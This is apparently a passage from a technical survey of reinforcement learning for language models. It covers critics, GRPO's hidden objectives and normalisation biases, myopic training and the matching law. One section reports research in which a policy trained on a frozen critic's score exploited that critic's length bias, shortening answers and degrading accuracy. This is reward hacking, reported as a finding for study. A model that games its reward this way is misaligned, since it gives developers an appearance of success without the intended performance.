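The privileged critic had the highest reward in all four experiments. Its lead over the ordinary critic was smallest on Reasoning Gym with groups of eight and largest on Sudoku. An ordinary critic has to work out much of the solution to judge a half-filled grid, whereas the privileged critic is given the solved grid and only has to compare the two.

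The evidence is still limited. Each result averages two or three runs and measures reward during training. Venkatraman and colleagues gave each method the same number of answers, but the critics used more computation than the group average did.

They also propose a cautious way to bring a critic into an existing GRPO system. Their TETHER baseline is a weighted average of the group baseline and the critic's estimate,

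$$b = (1-\rho)\, b_{\text{group}} + \rho\, V,$$

where $\rho$ starts at 0. After each batch, the algorithm adjusts $\rho$ towards the mixture that would have predicted the returns best, and uses the new weight only on the next batch, so that no answer affects its own baseline. TETHER did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks in a second set of experiments, which included formal mathematics proofs. Against the group average it won on two, drew on one and lost on Sudoku.

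### Can credit for tokens emerge without a critic?

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured each token's probability before and after an update and found that nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their answer's advantage, becoming less likely in right answers or more likely in wrong ones. Right and wrong answers had similar proportions of rising and falling tokens.

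The reason is that all the tokens in a batch share the model's parameters. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $j$, and $A_k$ the advantage of the answer that contains token $k$. After a small step of size $\eta$ on a batch of $N$ tokens,

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k \ne j} A_k\, \langle g_j, g_k\rangle\Big).$$

The first term is the effect of the token's own advantage. The sum is the effect of every other token, and it can outweigh the first term.

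Cheng and colleagues analyse only the model's final layer and show that this influence is strong mainly between two occurrences of the same token, when the model gave both a low probability. If those probabilities are $\pi_j$ and $\pi_k$, the influence is proportional to $(1-\pi_j)(1-\pi_k)$, which is 0.25 when both are 0.5 but only 0.0001 when both are 0.99. They tested this prediction by leaving selected tokens out of an update. Identical, low-confidence tokens had raised the probability of the token under study in 75% of cases, compared with 50% for tokens picked at random.

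Cheng and colleagues conclude that the updates cancel for text that right and wrong answers share. In the earlier example of four answers, the right one has an advantage of 0.75 and the three wrong ones have −0.25 each. If we assume a phrase has the same effect wherever it appears, we can measure the total update to it by adding up the advantages of the answers that contain it.

| Where the phrase appears | Total push |
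|---|---|
| All four answers | 0 |
| The right answer and one wrong answer | +0.5 |
| The right answer only | +0.75 |
| One wrong answer only | −0.25 |

Updates to stock phrases and formatting cancel out, while steps more common in right answers become more likely. When Cheng and colleagues trained on right answers alone, the updates went mostly to formatting and template words. Including wrong answers shifted the updates towards words central to the reasoning. Sampled continuations also showed that the tokens GRPO made more likely had a higher average value than those it made less likely, even within wrong answers.

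This is a plausible account of why critic-free training works as well as it does, but it doesn't make a critic redundant. Cancellation depends on which phrases go together with success in the sampled answers, whether or not they caused it. A wasted paragraph that appears only in the right answer still gets the full push of 0.75, and only further samples can correct this. The average difference in value was also only on the order of thousandths, though it grew as the researchers sampled more answers. It shrank or even reversed when nearly all the answers in a batch were right or nearly all were wrong.

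The hypothesis also led to a practical improvement. Training software often splits a large batch at random, so right and wrong answers to the same prompt can end up in different updates. Cheng and colleagues kept them together and balanced the number of right and wrong answers in each update. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model whose ordinary training run had collapsed, and by 4.2 and 1.7 percentage points for two smaller models. They compared only versions of GRPO, none with a critic, and only on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

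### What does a policy optimise if the critic is its reward?

A critic that has learned to predict success might also be able to judge it. Li, Li and colleagues took the critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, froze it, and continued training the policy with the critic's score as the only reward. They call this reward-free policy optimisation. The later stage needs no new labels, but the critic had already learned from 563,000 verified answers.

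The policy then no longer maximises the probability of a correct answer. It maximises the probability that the frozen critic approves of it. If $V(x,y)$ is the critic's score at the last token of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \Pr\big[\,V(x,y) - b(\ell) > \tau\,\big],$$

where $b(\ell)$ corrects for the answer's length $\ell$ and $\tau$ is a threshold. The researchers set both using 512 verified answers, on which the critic's verdict matched the verifier's 93.4% of the time.

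When a critic serves as the reward rather than as a baseline, its errors become part of the objective, and training pushes the policy towards them. The critic in this experiment tended to give longer answers lower scores, even among equally correct answers to the same problem. When its raw score was the reward, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps and in effect stopped reasoning.

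When the score was corrected for length but had no threshold, accuracy on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) peaked early at 29.2%, compared with a peak of 25.0% for PPO with a verifier. Accuracy then fell below PPO's as the policy exploited the remaining length bias. With the threshold, a higher score earns nothing extra once an answer has passed, and training remained stable for more than 300 steps.

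The version with the threshold averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks after 300 steps, against 41.8% for PPO with a verifier. Both started from the same policy at 40.0%, so there was little room for a difference to appear. On the training problems, PPO with the verifier raised the share of correct answers from 52.2% to 55.8%, while training with the frozen critic raised it from about 52% to between 53% and 54%. The critic also accepted too many answers as training went on. Its acceptance rate was up to 1 percentage point above the verifier's at first and about 5 points above it by step 300.

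When an answer is finished, the frozen critic works like an ordinary reward model, because nothing the policy does later can change the outcome. When an answer is unfinished, the critic predicts how an earlier version of the policy would have continued. Li, Li and colleagues see this as an advantage, because training doesn't have to wait for long answers to finish. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut off about half the answers, their method did slightly better than PPO with a verifier under the same limit and used 19% less computing time.

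With a limit of 1,024 tokens, however, fewer than 1% of answers finished, and only 21% of the answers the critic approved were correct. Training a policy on the raw score under this limit raised the share of training problems it solved within 1,024 tokens from 5.5% to 19.3%. But its accuracy on test problems, where it could write longer answers, fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

### Agents that act over many turns

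A language model that browses the web or operates software writes a response, receives the environment's reaction, and writes again. An episode may contain dozens of these decisions but earn only a single reward at the end. *TRCA* (2026) notes that GRPO and RLOO work well for single answers but offer limited guidance here, since every decision in an episode gets the same score. Sampling continuations is also harder, because the environment can be unpredictable and returning to an earlier point may be impossible.

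One way to train without a critic is to compare individual decisions instead of whole episodes. *TRCA* describes GiGPO, which finds states that several episodes share, such as the same web page, and compares the agent's actions there. *GAGPO* (2026) bootstraps from values estimated from a group of episodes. Neither method trains a second network, but both bring back the value estimates for mid-episode states that GRPO had dropped.

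Other papers bring back the critic but change the unit it evaluates. *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats a whole turn as one action, so an episode of 20 turns has 20 steps instead of several thousand, one per token. The critic makes far fewer predictions, and credit passes back through fewer steps. *Turn-PPO* reports more stable training as a result, and advises a higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy. *VETTA* (2026) estimates values for both turns and tokens, and reduces the computation needed by building the critic from only some of the language model's layers.

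A critic for a robot can be much smaller still. In *CaPtain*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to control a simulated robot arm by writing code, with up to 60 requests per episode. The policy works from camera images and text reports, while the critic reads 36 numbers from the simulator, such as the distance between the gripper and its target, and predicts the probability of success. The critic consists of five small networks, so the memory argument against critics hardly applies.

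Each request gets credit for the change it makes to the predicted probability, much like the step-by-step changes in value for the delivery robot. A request for another look at the scene gets almost no credit, while a successful grasp gets a lot. Fan and colleagues had to leave out some inputs, such as the number of failed requests so far, because the critic's predictions relied on them as a measure of elapsed time, and they received credit that belonged to grasping.

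The model's success rate on unseen episodes of LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, rose from 55.4% after learning from example episodes to 73.8% after reinforcement learning. This gain comes from the whole reinforcement-learning stage, so it doesn't show how much the critic contributed. The method also needs a simulator that records the true state of the task, which an agent on the open web doesn't have.

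## Can a critic-free method change the objective by accident?

Training without a critic doesn't by itself change what a policy maximises, but some critic-free methods change it through steps that look like routine rescaling. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and its original version also divides by the length of the answer. The first step changes how much weight each prompt gets, and the second changes how much weight each answer gets. Subtracting the group mean normally leaves the objective unchanged, but not when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group.

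### Subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation

With $K$ answers to each prompt, subtracting the group mean gives RLOO's unbiased update multiplied by $(K-1)/K$, as in the earlier example with four answers. This factor is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't change the objective.

The standard deviation, however, differs between prompts. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is then $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. In a very large group, the observed standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Leaving aside clipping and the penalty for drifting from a reference model, GRPO's average update for the prompt is

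$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

whereas REINFORCE follows $\nabla_\theta\, p$. The objective behind GRPO's update is the function of $p$ whose derivative equals this weight:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = 2 \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}} \cdot \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

With large groups, GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts instead of the average of $p$. Davis and Recht (2025) derive this in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and apply the same method to other algorithms. Training only on the correct answers in each group roughly maximises $\log p$, and dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation roughly maximises $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

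The weight is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$, so the same small gain in success rate counts about five times as much on the hard prompt. The weight is also about 10 at $p = 0.99$, so GRPO puts extra weight on very easy prompts too.

In practice, groups often have only 8 or 16 answers, which makes the effect much weaker. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for finite groups, from which one can calculate these weights:

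| Success probability | Weight in a very large group | Weight in a group of 8 | Groups of 8 that give no update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.86 | 1% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 43% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 10.05 | 2.61 | 92% |

At $p = 0.01$, most groups of 8 contain no right answer, so all their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Averaged over all groups, the hard prompt has only 1.4 times the weight of a prompt with $p = 0.5$. With groups of 64, the ratio is 3.4. Without division by the standard deviation, every prompt would have a weight of 7/8 with groups of 8, whatever its success probability.

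A high weight can still produce a small update, because the weight multiplies $\nabla_\theta\, p$, which tends to be small when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's update from one group is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and that without dividing by the standard deviation it is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. A group with one right answer in eight therefore has about 66% as much influence as an evenly split group with the division, and 44% as much without it, if the right and wrong answers differ by the same amount in both groups.

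### When does the weighting change the policy?

If a model can learn to answer each prompt correctly without getting worse at another, both objectives have the same best policy, which answers every prompt correctly. Any other objective that rises with $p$ on every prompt also has this best policy. The weighting then affects only how training reaches it. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these transformations of $p$ to $p$ itself, though they also say the transformations' practical effects are hard to guess when there are many prompts.

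When prompts compete for a model's limited capacity, the best policy can differ. Suppose a developer can end up with either of two policies:

| | Success on prompt 1 | Success on prompt 2 | Average success | Average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.305 | 0.99 |
| Policy B | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.295 | 1.04 |

Policy A gives more right answers, but policy B scores higher on GRPO's large-group objective. A developer might reasonably want that, for instance to make progress on problems the model almost never solves. But raising a success rate from 0.95 to 0.99 also increases the objective about twice as much as raising another from 0.50 to 0.56, which is harder to justify.

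The best policy can differ even on a single prompt if training also penalises drift from a reference model. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) compares GRPO with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. GRPO divides rewards by their spread, so the spread also affects how strongly training favours better answers. Without this division, GRPO treats rewards in the standard way, but its objective still differs because the gradient of its penalty is not the usual one.

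Their analysis also shows that in groups of two, the better answer always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however small or large the difference in reward. GRPO then favours whatever wins more comparisons, even if it earns less on average. In the toy problem, suppose that 45% of the time the agent finishes in M. Waiting is worth 0.45 × 2.7 = 1.215, which is more than the 1 from taking, but it beats taking in only 45% of comparisons. An agent trained by GRPO in groups of two would therefore at first learn to take the 1, while an agent that followed the gradient of expected return would learn to wait.

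### Length normalisation and Dr. GRPO

GRPO's original objective averages over the tokens of each answer, which divides the answer's advantage by its length. In the earlier example with one right answer in four, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. If one wrong answer has 200 tokens and another has 2,000, each token gets −0.0029 in the first and −0.00029 in the second. The update therefore discourages short wrong answers more than long ones, and among right answers it favours short ones.

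This division also breaks the proof that a baseline is harmless. Let $R$ be the reward for an answer $y$, $L$ its length and $b$ a fixed baseline. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{L}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\Big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R}{L}\Big] - b\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{L}\Big].$$

The last term would be $b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$ without the division. Because of the division, the baseline pushes the policy towards longer answers, more strongly when the average reward is higher. The first term pushes towards short, correct answers, so the net effect on length depends on how often the model is correct.

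Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias while studying DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. Its answers grew longer throughout training, which many researchers took as a sign of more sophisticated reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that length normalisation may explain part of the growth. They propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. In their experiments, wrong answers stopped getting longer and longer while the model reasoned about as well as before, so the main benefit was fewer wasted tokens.

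Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, where it predates GRPO, so removing the critic didn't cause this problem. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every training sequence has the same length.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, weights every token in a batch equally, whichever answer it belongs to. According to *λ-GRPO* (2025), such changes only partly reduce the length bias. The bias may also matter less for some results than others. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its experiments with Liu and colleagues' correction and found the same performance trends as with standard GRPO.

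### Overconfident forecasts

Dividing by the standard deviation is more clearly harmful when a model forecasts random events. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability $\hat{p}$ that an event would happen. The reward was $\log \hat{p}$ if it happened and $\log(1-\hat{p})$ if it didn't, so a model maximises its expected reward by stating the true probability.

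All the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome, and the spread of their rewards depends on that outcome. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 and the model's forecasts cluster closely around 0.8. A small change in $\hat{p}$ changes $\log(1-\hat{p})$ four times as much as $\log \hat{p}$, so the standard deviation of the rewards is four times as large when the event doesn't happen. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

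Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to any number of outcomes. In large groups, GRPO's update pushes the forecast towards a distorted target,

$$\tilde{q}(k) \propto \frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k},$$

where $q(k)$ is the true probability of outcome $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rewards when it occurs. (The formula here omits a small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation.) For two outcomes and closely clustered forecasts, this amounts to multiplying the true odds by the odds of the current forecast. With a true probability of 0.8 and a forecast of 0.8, the target has odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Once the forecasts reach 0.94, the target moves to 0.985, and so on towards certainty.

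Bereket and Leskovec found this pattern in a simulation with 20 categories of event, each with its own probability. Training with GRPO produced the highest available forecast for every category with a probability above 0.5 and the lowest for every category below that. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to predict whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

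| Method | Simulation: calibration error | Simulation: accuracy | Gene experiments: calibration error | Gene experiments: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here only measures whether a forecast is on the right side of 0.5, so it doesn't reveal the problem. RLOO also has no critic but is well calibrated, so the problem comes from the division. Mathematics problems have fixed right answers, which is probably why the same distortion attracted less attention there.

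Ye and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger model that searched news articles before forecasting real events. Two training runs that differed only in whether they used the division had about the same accuracy, but the run with it gave worse probabilities, with forecasts that became too extreme. The formula implies that with several outcomes, the division could also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

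### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Developers sometimes reward a model for varied answers, for example by adding a bonus when an answer differs from the others in its group. Each answer then affects the rewards of the others, and therefore the group mean. The mean is no longer a baseline independent of the answer, so subtracting it changes the objective.

Suppose two answers each have a quality of 0.8 and each get a bonus of 1 if they differ. Both rewards are then 1.8 if the answers differ and 0.8 if they are identical. Either way, each reward equals the group mean, so both advantages are zero and the bonus can't train the model to vary its answers.

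Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, analyse the general case. For an answer $y$, let $\text{own}(y)$ be its own expected reward and $\text{ext}(y)$ the expected total reward of the others in its group. The average update increases the probability of answers with a high

$$\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y),$$

where $\alpha = 1$ gives the true gradient of the group's average reward. GRPO and RLOO have $\alpha = -1/(K-1)$, so they favour answers that lower the rewards of the others. For a bonus based on pairwise differences, GRPO keeps none of the intended weight in groups of two, a third in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. However large the group, it never keeps as much as half.

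The proposed correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward. The test used a 9-billion-parameter model that answered survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The reward encouraged the model to match the country's real distribution of answers. The table shows the results for groups of two.

| Method | $\alpha$ | Squared error on new questions |
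|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 0.197 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | −1 | 0.491 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline from outside the group | 0 | 0.131 |
| Team-GRPO | 1 | 0.081 |

GRPO nearly always gave the majority answer and ended up further from public opinion than the untrained model. Restoring the division left the error almost unchanged, at 0.508. With groups of eight, GRPO's error was still 0.179, compared with 0.077 for Team-GRPO.

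A developer can sometimes keep GRPO and increase the bonus to make up for the lost weight. A simple pairwise bonus needs to be three times as large in groups of four, but no increase helps in groups of two. If the bonus also depends on each answer's quality, GRPO's update may not be the gradient of any objective, much like policy-gradient updates that leave out $\gamma^t$.

### The case for normalising

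Dividing by the standard deviation can also make training faster. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, relate this to curvature, which measures how quickly a prompt's gradient changes as the policy moves. They prove that, near the current policy, a prompt's curvature is at most proportional to the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. High curvature requires small steps, so dividing by the standard deviation allows larger steps on prompts where the curvature is low.

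Under certain assumptions, GRPO has a better guaranteed rate of convergence than REINFORCE if the standard deviation of the reward, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. The standard deviation for a prompt is 0.4 when the model solves it 20% or 80% of the time. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single right answer to each prompt and no interference between the updates for different prompts. The last assumption largely rules out competition between prompts, so the proof covers the case where reweighting them does the least harm.

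In Ge and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation worked better than dividing by one common number or not dividing at all. The improvement appeared in the middle of training, when the standard deviations differed most between prompts. They found no statistically significant difference for a 7-billion-parameter model.

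They also propose IS-GRPO, which chooses prompts in proportion to their standard deviation. It trains less often on the prompts that GRPO weights more heavily, so the average update still points towards a higher average success rate. This keeps the adaptive step size without changing the objective. IS-GRPO had a small lead at 7 billion parameters.

Extra weight on hard prompts can also be useful. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO made almost no progress on them. However, the extra weight has no effect when every answer in a group fails. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model that failed every attempt in 98% of its groups. After group-relative training, its success rate was 0.0%.

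## What does an agent optimise if it learns only from immediate rewards?

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0$, an agent learns a greedy policy that picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, regardless of which state it leads to. This is usually called myopic training. Removing the critic is a much smaller change, because the agent still learns from the later rewards in the observed return.

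### Take or wait at γ = 0

At $\gamma = 0$, the Q-learning update loses its last term and becomes

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[r_t - Q(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Each estimate now tends towards the average reward that comes straight after the action. In the toy problem, that is 1 for taking, 0 for waiting, 3 for finishing and 0 for quitting, so the agent takes the 1 and gives up the 3. If an occasional random action brings it to M, it learns to finish there, but this doesn't change its estimate for waiting.

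REINFORCE goes wrong in the same way if $r_t$ replaces $G_t$. When the agent picks each action half the time, the average gradient for waiting is −0.25 with $r_t$ and 0.0875 with $G_t$. Training on $r_t$ therefore makes waiting less likely, however good the agent is at finishing.

To see what the update leaves out, write the expected return as a sum over states:

$$J = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, r(s,a).$$

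Myopic training ignores how the policy affects the frequency of visits to each state, $d^\pi(s)$. In the toy problem, the derivative of the return with respect to the probability $p$ of waiting is $-1 + 2.7q$, where $q$ is the probability of finishing in M. The −1 is the reward the agent gives up in S, and the $2.7q$ comes from visiting M more often. A myopic agent learns only from the −1, whereas an update that uses $Q^\pi$ includes both terms.

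Strictly speaking, the myopic update is not the gradient of any objective. Its two components in the toy problem, $-p'$ and $3pq'$, fail the same gradient test as the earlier update without $\gamma^t$. This hardly matters if every state has its own parameters, because each state's policy then increases that state's immediate reward and ends up greedy. In a neural network, states share parameters, so the result is a compromise between their immediate rewards. The states the agent visits most have the most influence on this compromise, and which states those are depends on the policy.

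### When nothing is lost

Training on immediate rewards alone loses nothing in a bandit problem, because the current action doesn't affect later rewards. *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* simulated a learner choosing between two options that were rewarded 75% and 25% of the time. The learner used only immediate rewards and steadily shifted its choices towards the better option.

The same is true when the state varies, as long as the agent doesn't influence which state comes next. A program that picks a treatment for each of a series of unrelated patients loses nothing by ignoring later patients' outcomes, and including them would only add noise.

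RLOO treats a language model's whole answer as one action, and the next prompt doesn't depend on that answer, so this is also a bandit problem. But if each token were a separate action, a myopic update would train only the last token, because every earlier token has an immediate reward of 0.

### The matching law

In many laboratory experiments, an animal's past choices affect what its options pay, although nothing it can see has changed. Animals in such experiments often follow a rule that the psychologist Richard Herrnstein described in 1961. If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of times an animal chooses two options, and $I_A$ and $I_B$ are the total rewards it gets from them, the matching law is

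$$\frac{N_A}{N_A + N_B} = \frac{I_A}{I_A + I_B}.$$

A pigeon that gets 60 of its 80 food pellets from the left key, for example, makes three quarters of its pecks there. Rearranging the equation gives $I_A/N_A = I_B/N_B$, so both options give the same average reward per choice.

The matching law differs from probability matching, which means choosing each option in proportion to how often it pays off. With fixed payoff rates of 75% and 25%, a probability matcher picks the better option 75% of the time. An animal that always picks the better option satisfies the matching law, because that option accounts for all its choices and all its rewards.

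Loewenstein and Seung (2006), in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, proposed a neural explanation. Suppose the strength $W$ of a connection between neurons changes after each choice by

$$\Delta W = \varphi\, R\,\big(N - \mathbb{E}[N]\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $N$ is a measure of neural activity and $\varphi$ sets the speed of learning. The average change is proportional to the covariance of reward and activity, which is positive if reward tends to be higher when activity is higher. Loewenstein and Seung proved that when learning of this kind settles down, the result is matching. If A still paid more per choice than B, activity that favours A would go together with higher reward, and the connections would keep changing.

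They also proved that learning driven by the sum of the covariances between reward and *all past* activities leads to maximisation. REINFORCE has the same two versions. Since $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ averages to zero, its product with the immediate reward is, on average, the covariance of that reward with the current choice. The version with an eligibility trace adds the covariances of each reward with past choices.

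### How a myopic agent drifts to a worse payoff

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between A and B, and $x$ is its recent share of choices of A. A pays $8 - 6x$ and B always pays 2. If the agent picks A with a fixed probability, its average reward is

$$x(8 - 6x) + 2(1 - x) = 2 + 6x - 6x^2.$$

| Share of A | A pays | B pays | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 6.5 | 2 | 3.125 |
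| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.125 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best share is 0.5, which earns 3.5 per choice. But A pays more than B at every share below 1, so an agent that compares immediate payoffs keeps choosing A more often until it earns only 2. Psychologists call this drift melioration. *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* shows that, with two options, covariance learning on average follows the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. The probability $p_i$ of choosing option $i$ changes at the rate

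$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \eta\, p_i\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid i] - \mathbb{E}[R]\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In this example the share of A grows at the rate $6\eta x(1-x)^2$, which is positive everywhere between 0 and 1. Even an agent that starts at the best share moves away from it.

Increasing $x$ changes the average reward at a rate of $(6 - 6x) - 6x$. The first term is the gain from choosing A instead of B at the current rewards, and the second is the loss from the fall in A's reward. The two terms cancel at $x = 0.5$, but the myopic agent learns only from the first.

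*When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* (Sakai and Fukai, 2008) proved more generally that any method that seeks the highest average reward but ignores how past choices affect payoffs leads to matching. In one of the paper's tasks, the chance of a reward depended on the current choice and the one before it.

| Current choice | After choosing 1 | After choosing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0% | 100% |
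| Option 2 | 20% | 40% |

A matching agent picks option 1 three quarters of the time and earns 0.25 per choice. An agent that picks option 1 with the best fixed probability, one quarter, earns 0.45, and one that alternates between the options earns 0.6.

An actor-critic agent also matched in this task. It had no record of its previous choice, so its critic gave the situation the same value after either option, and that value couldn't favour either. Q-learning without a record of past choices did not match, and at its greediest setting it ended up always choosing option 2, which earns 0.4. In a second task, where the last two choices also affected the reward, an actor-critic agent that remembered both earned the maximum.

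An animal that follows the matching law may therefore be short-sighted, or it may care about later rewards without knowing that its past choices affect them. Its choices in such a task don't show which explanation is right. Matching isn't always a poor policy. In many experiments, a reward becomes available at random times and stays until the animal collects it, so an option is more likely to yield a reward the longer the animal has neglected it. According to *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses*, matching is then the best policy for an animal that chooses at random with fixed probabilities, though a well-chosen fixed sequence would do better.

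The covariance theory also fits a common deviation from the matching law. Animals often undermatch, meaning their choices are less lopsided than their rewards. Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, showed that this happens in a model whose connections imperfectly subtract the average activity or reward. This support is indirect because other learning rules can also produce matching.

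### Putting the future into the reward

A myopic agent can act well over the long run if its reward already accounts for the future. Suppose the designer of the toy problem replaces each reward with the optimal action-value: 1 for taking, 2.7 for waiting, 3 for finishing and 0 for quitting. The greedy policy then waits and finishes. Using the optimal advantages as rewards (−1.7, 0, 0 and −3, in the same order) gives the same policy.

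An agent doesn't need foresight if its immediate rewards already account for each action's long-term consequences. $Q^*$ would be such a reward, but computing it exactly requires solving the problem first. RUDDER estimates suitable rewards from complete episodes, and an overseer could also supply them by judging each action.

Action-values and advantages have different effects as rewards for an agent that does look ahead. Suppose M has a third action, "stall", which pays nothing and leaves the agent in M. Its optimal action-value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If action-values are the rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$, stalling forever gives a return of 27, while finishing gives 3, so the agent would never collect any of the original reward. If advantages are the rewards, each stall gives −0.3 and finishing gives 0. Optimal actions always have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative one, so a policy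 that is optimal for the original reward also maximises the return from advantages, at any discount factor.

Advantages are closely related to reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

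where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. If the potential is 0 at the end of an episode of $T$ steps, the additions cancel out except for the first:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy's return from the starting state changes by the same amount, so the policies keep the same ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can change the best policy in some environment. For instance, a bonus of 1 for every arrival in M makes stalling forever worth 10, more than the 3 for finishing. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential.

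If the potential is the optimal value function, the shaped reward is $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$. Its average is the optimal advantage, so a myopic agent can act optimally. With an imperfect potential, a myopic agent in S compares $0.9\,\Phi(M)$ for waiting with 1 for taking, so it waits only if $\Phi(M)$ is above 1.11. An agent that maximises return with $\gamma = 0.9$ learns to wait whatever the potential is, because the shaping terms cancel when the agent and the shaping use the same discount factor.

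Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial action-values include the potential. For an ordinary agent, the potential therefore acts as an initial estimate that experience can correct. A myopic agent can't correct it because the potential is a permanent part of the immediate reward, which is all the agent learns from.

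### Shorter horizons

Most agents use a discount factor between 0 and 1, so they give later rewards less weight than immediate ones. The table shows how large a later reward must be to match a reward of 1 now.

| Discount factor | 1 step later | 10 steps later | 50 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No reward is enough | No reward is enough | No reward is enough |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,024 | About $10^{15}$ |
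| 0.9 | 1.11 | 2.87 | 194 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.65 |

At $\gamma = 0.5$, an agent may accept a small loss for a gain on the next step or two, but hardly ever for a gain ten steps away. At $\gamma = 0$, training never favours an action that gives up immediate reward, even if the action would bring useful information.

A short horizon can still give better results by the designer's own long-term measure. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015), an agent estimates from data how its environment responds, then computes the best policy for that estimate. When data are scarce, the estimate is often wrong, and a lower discount factor makes the agent rely on it less.

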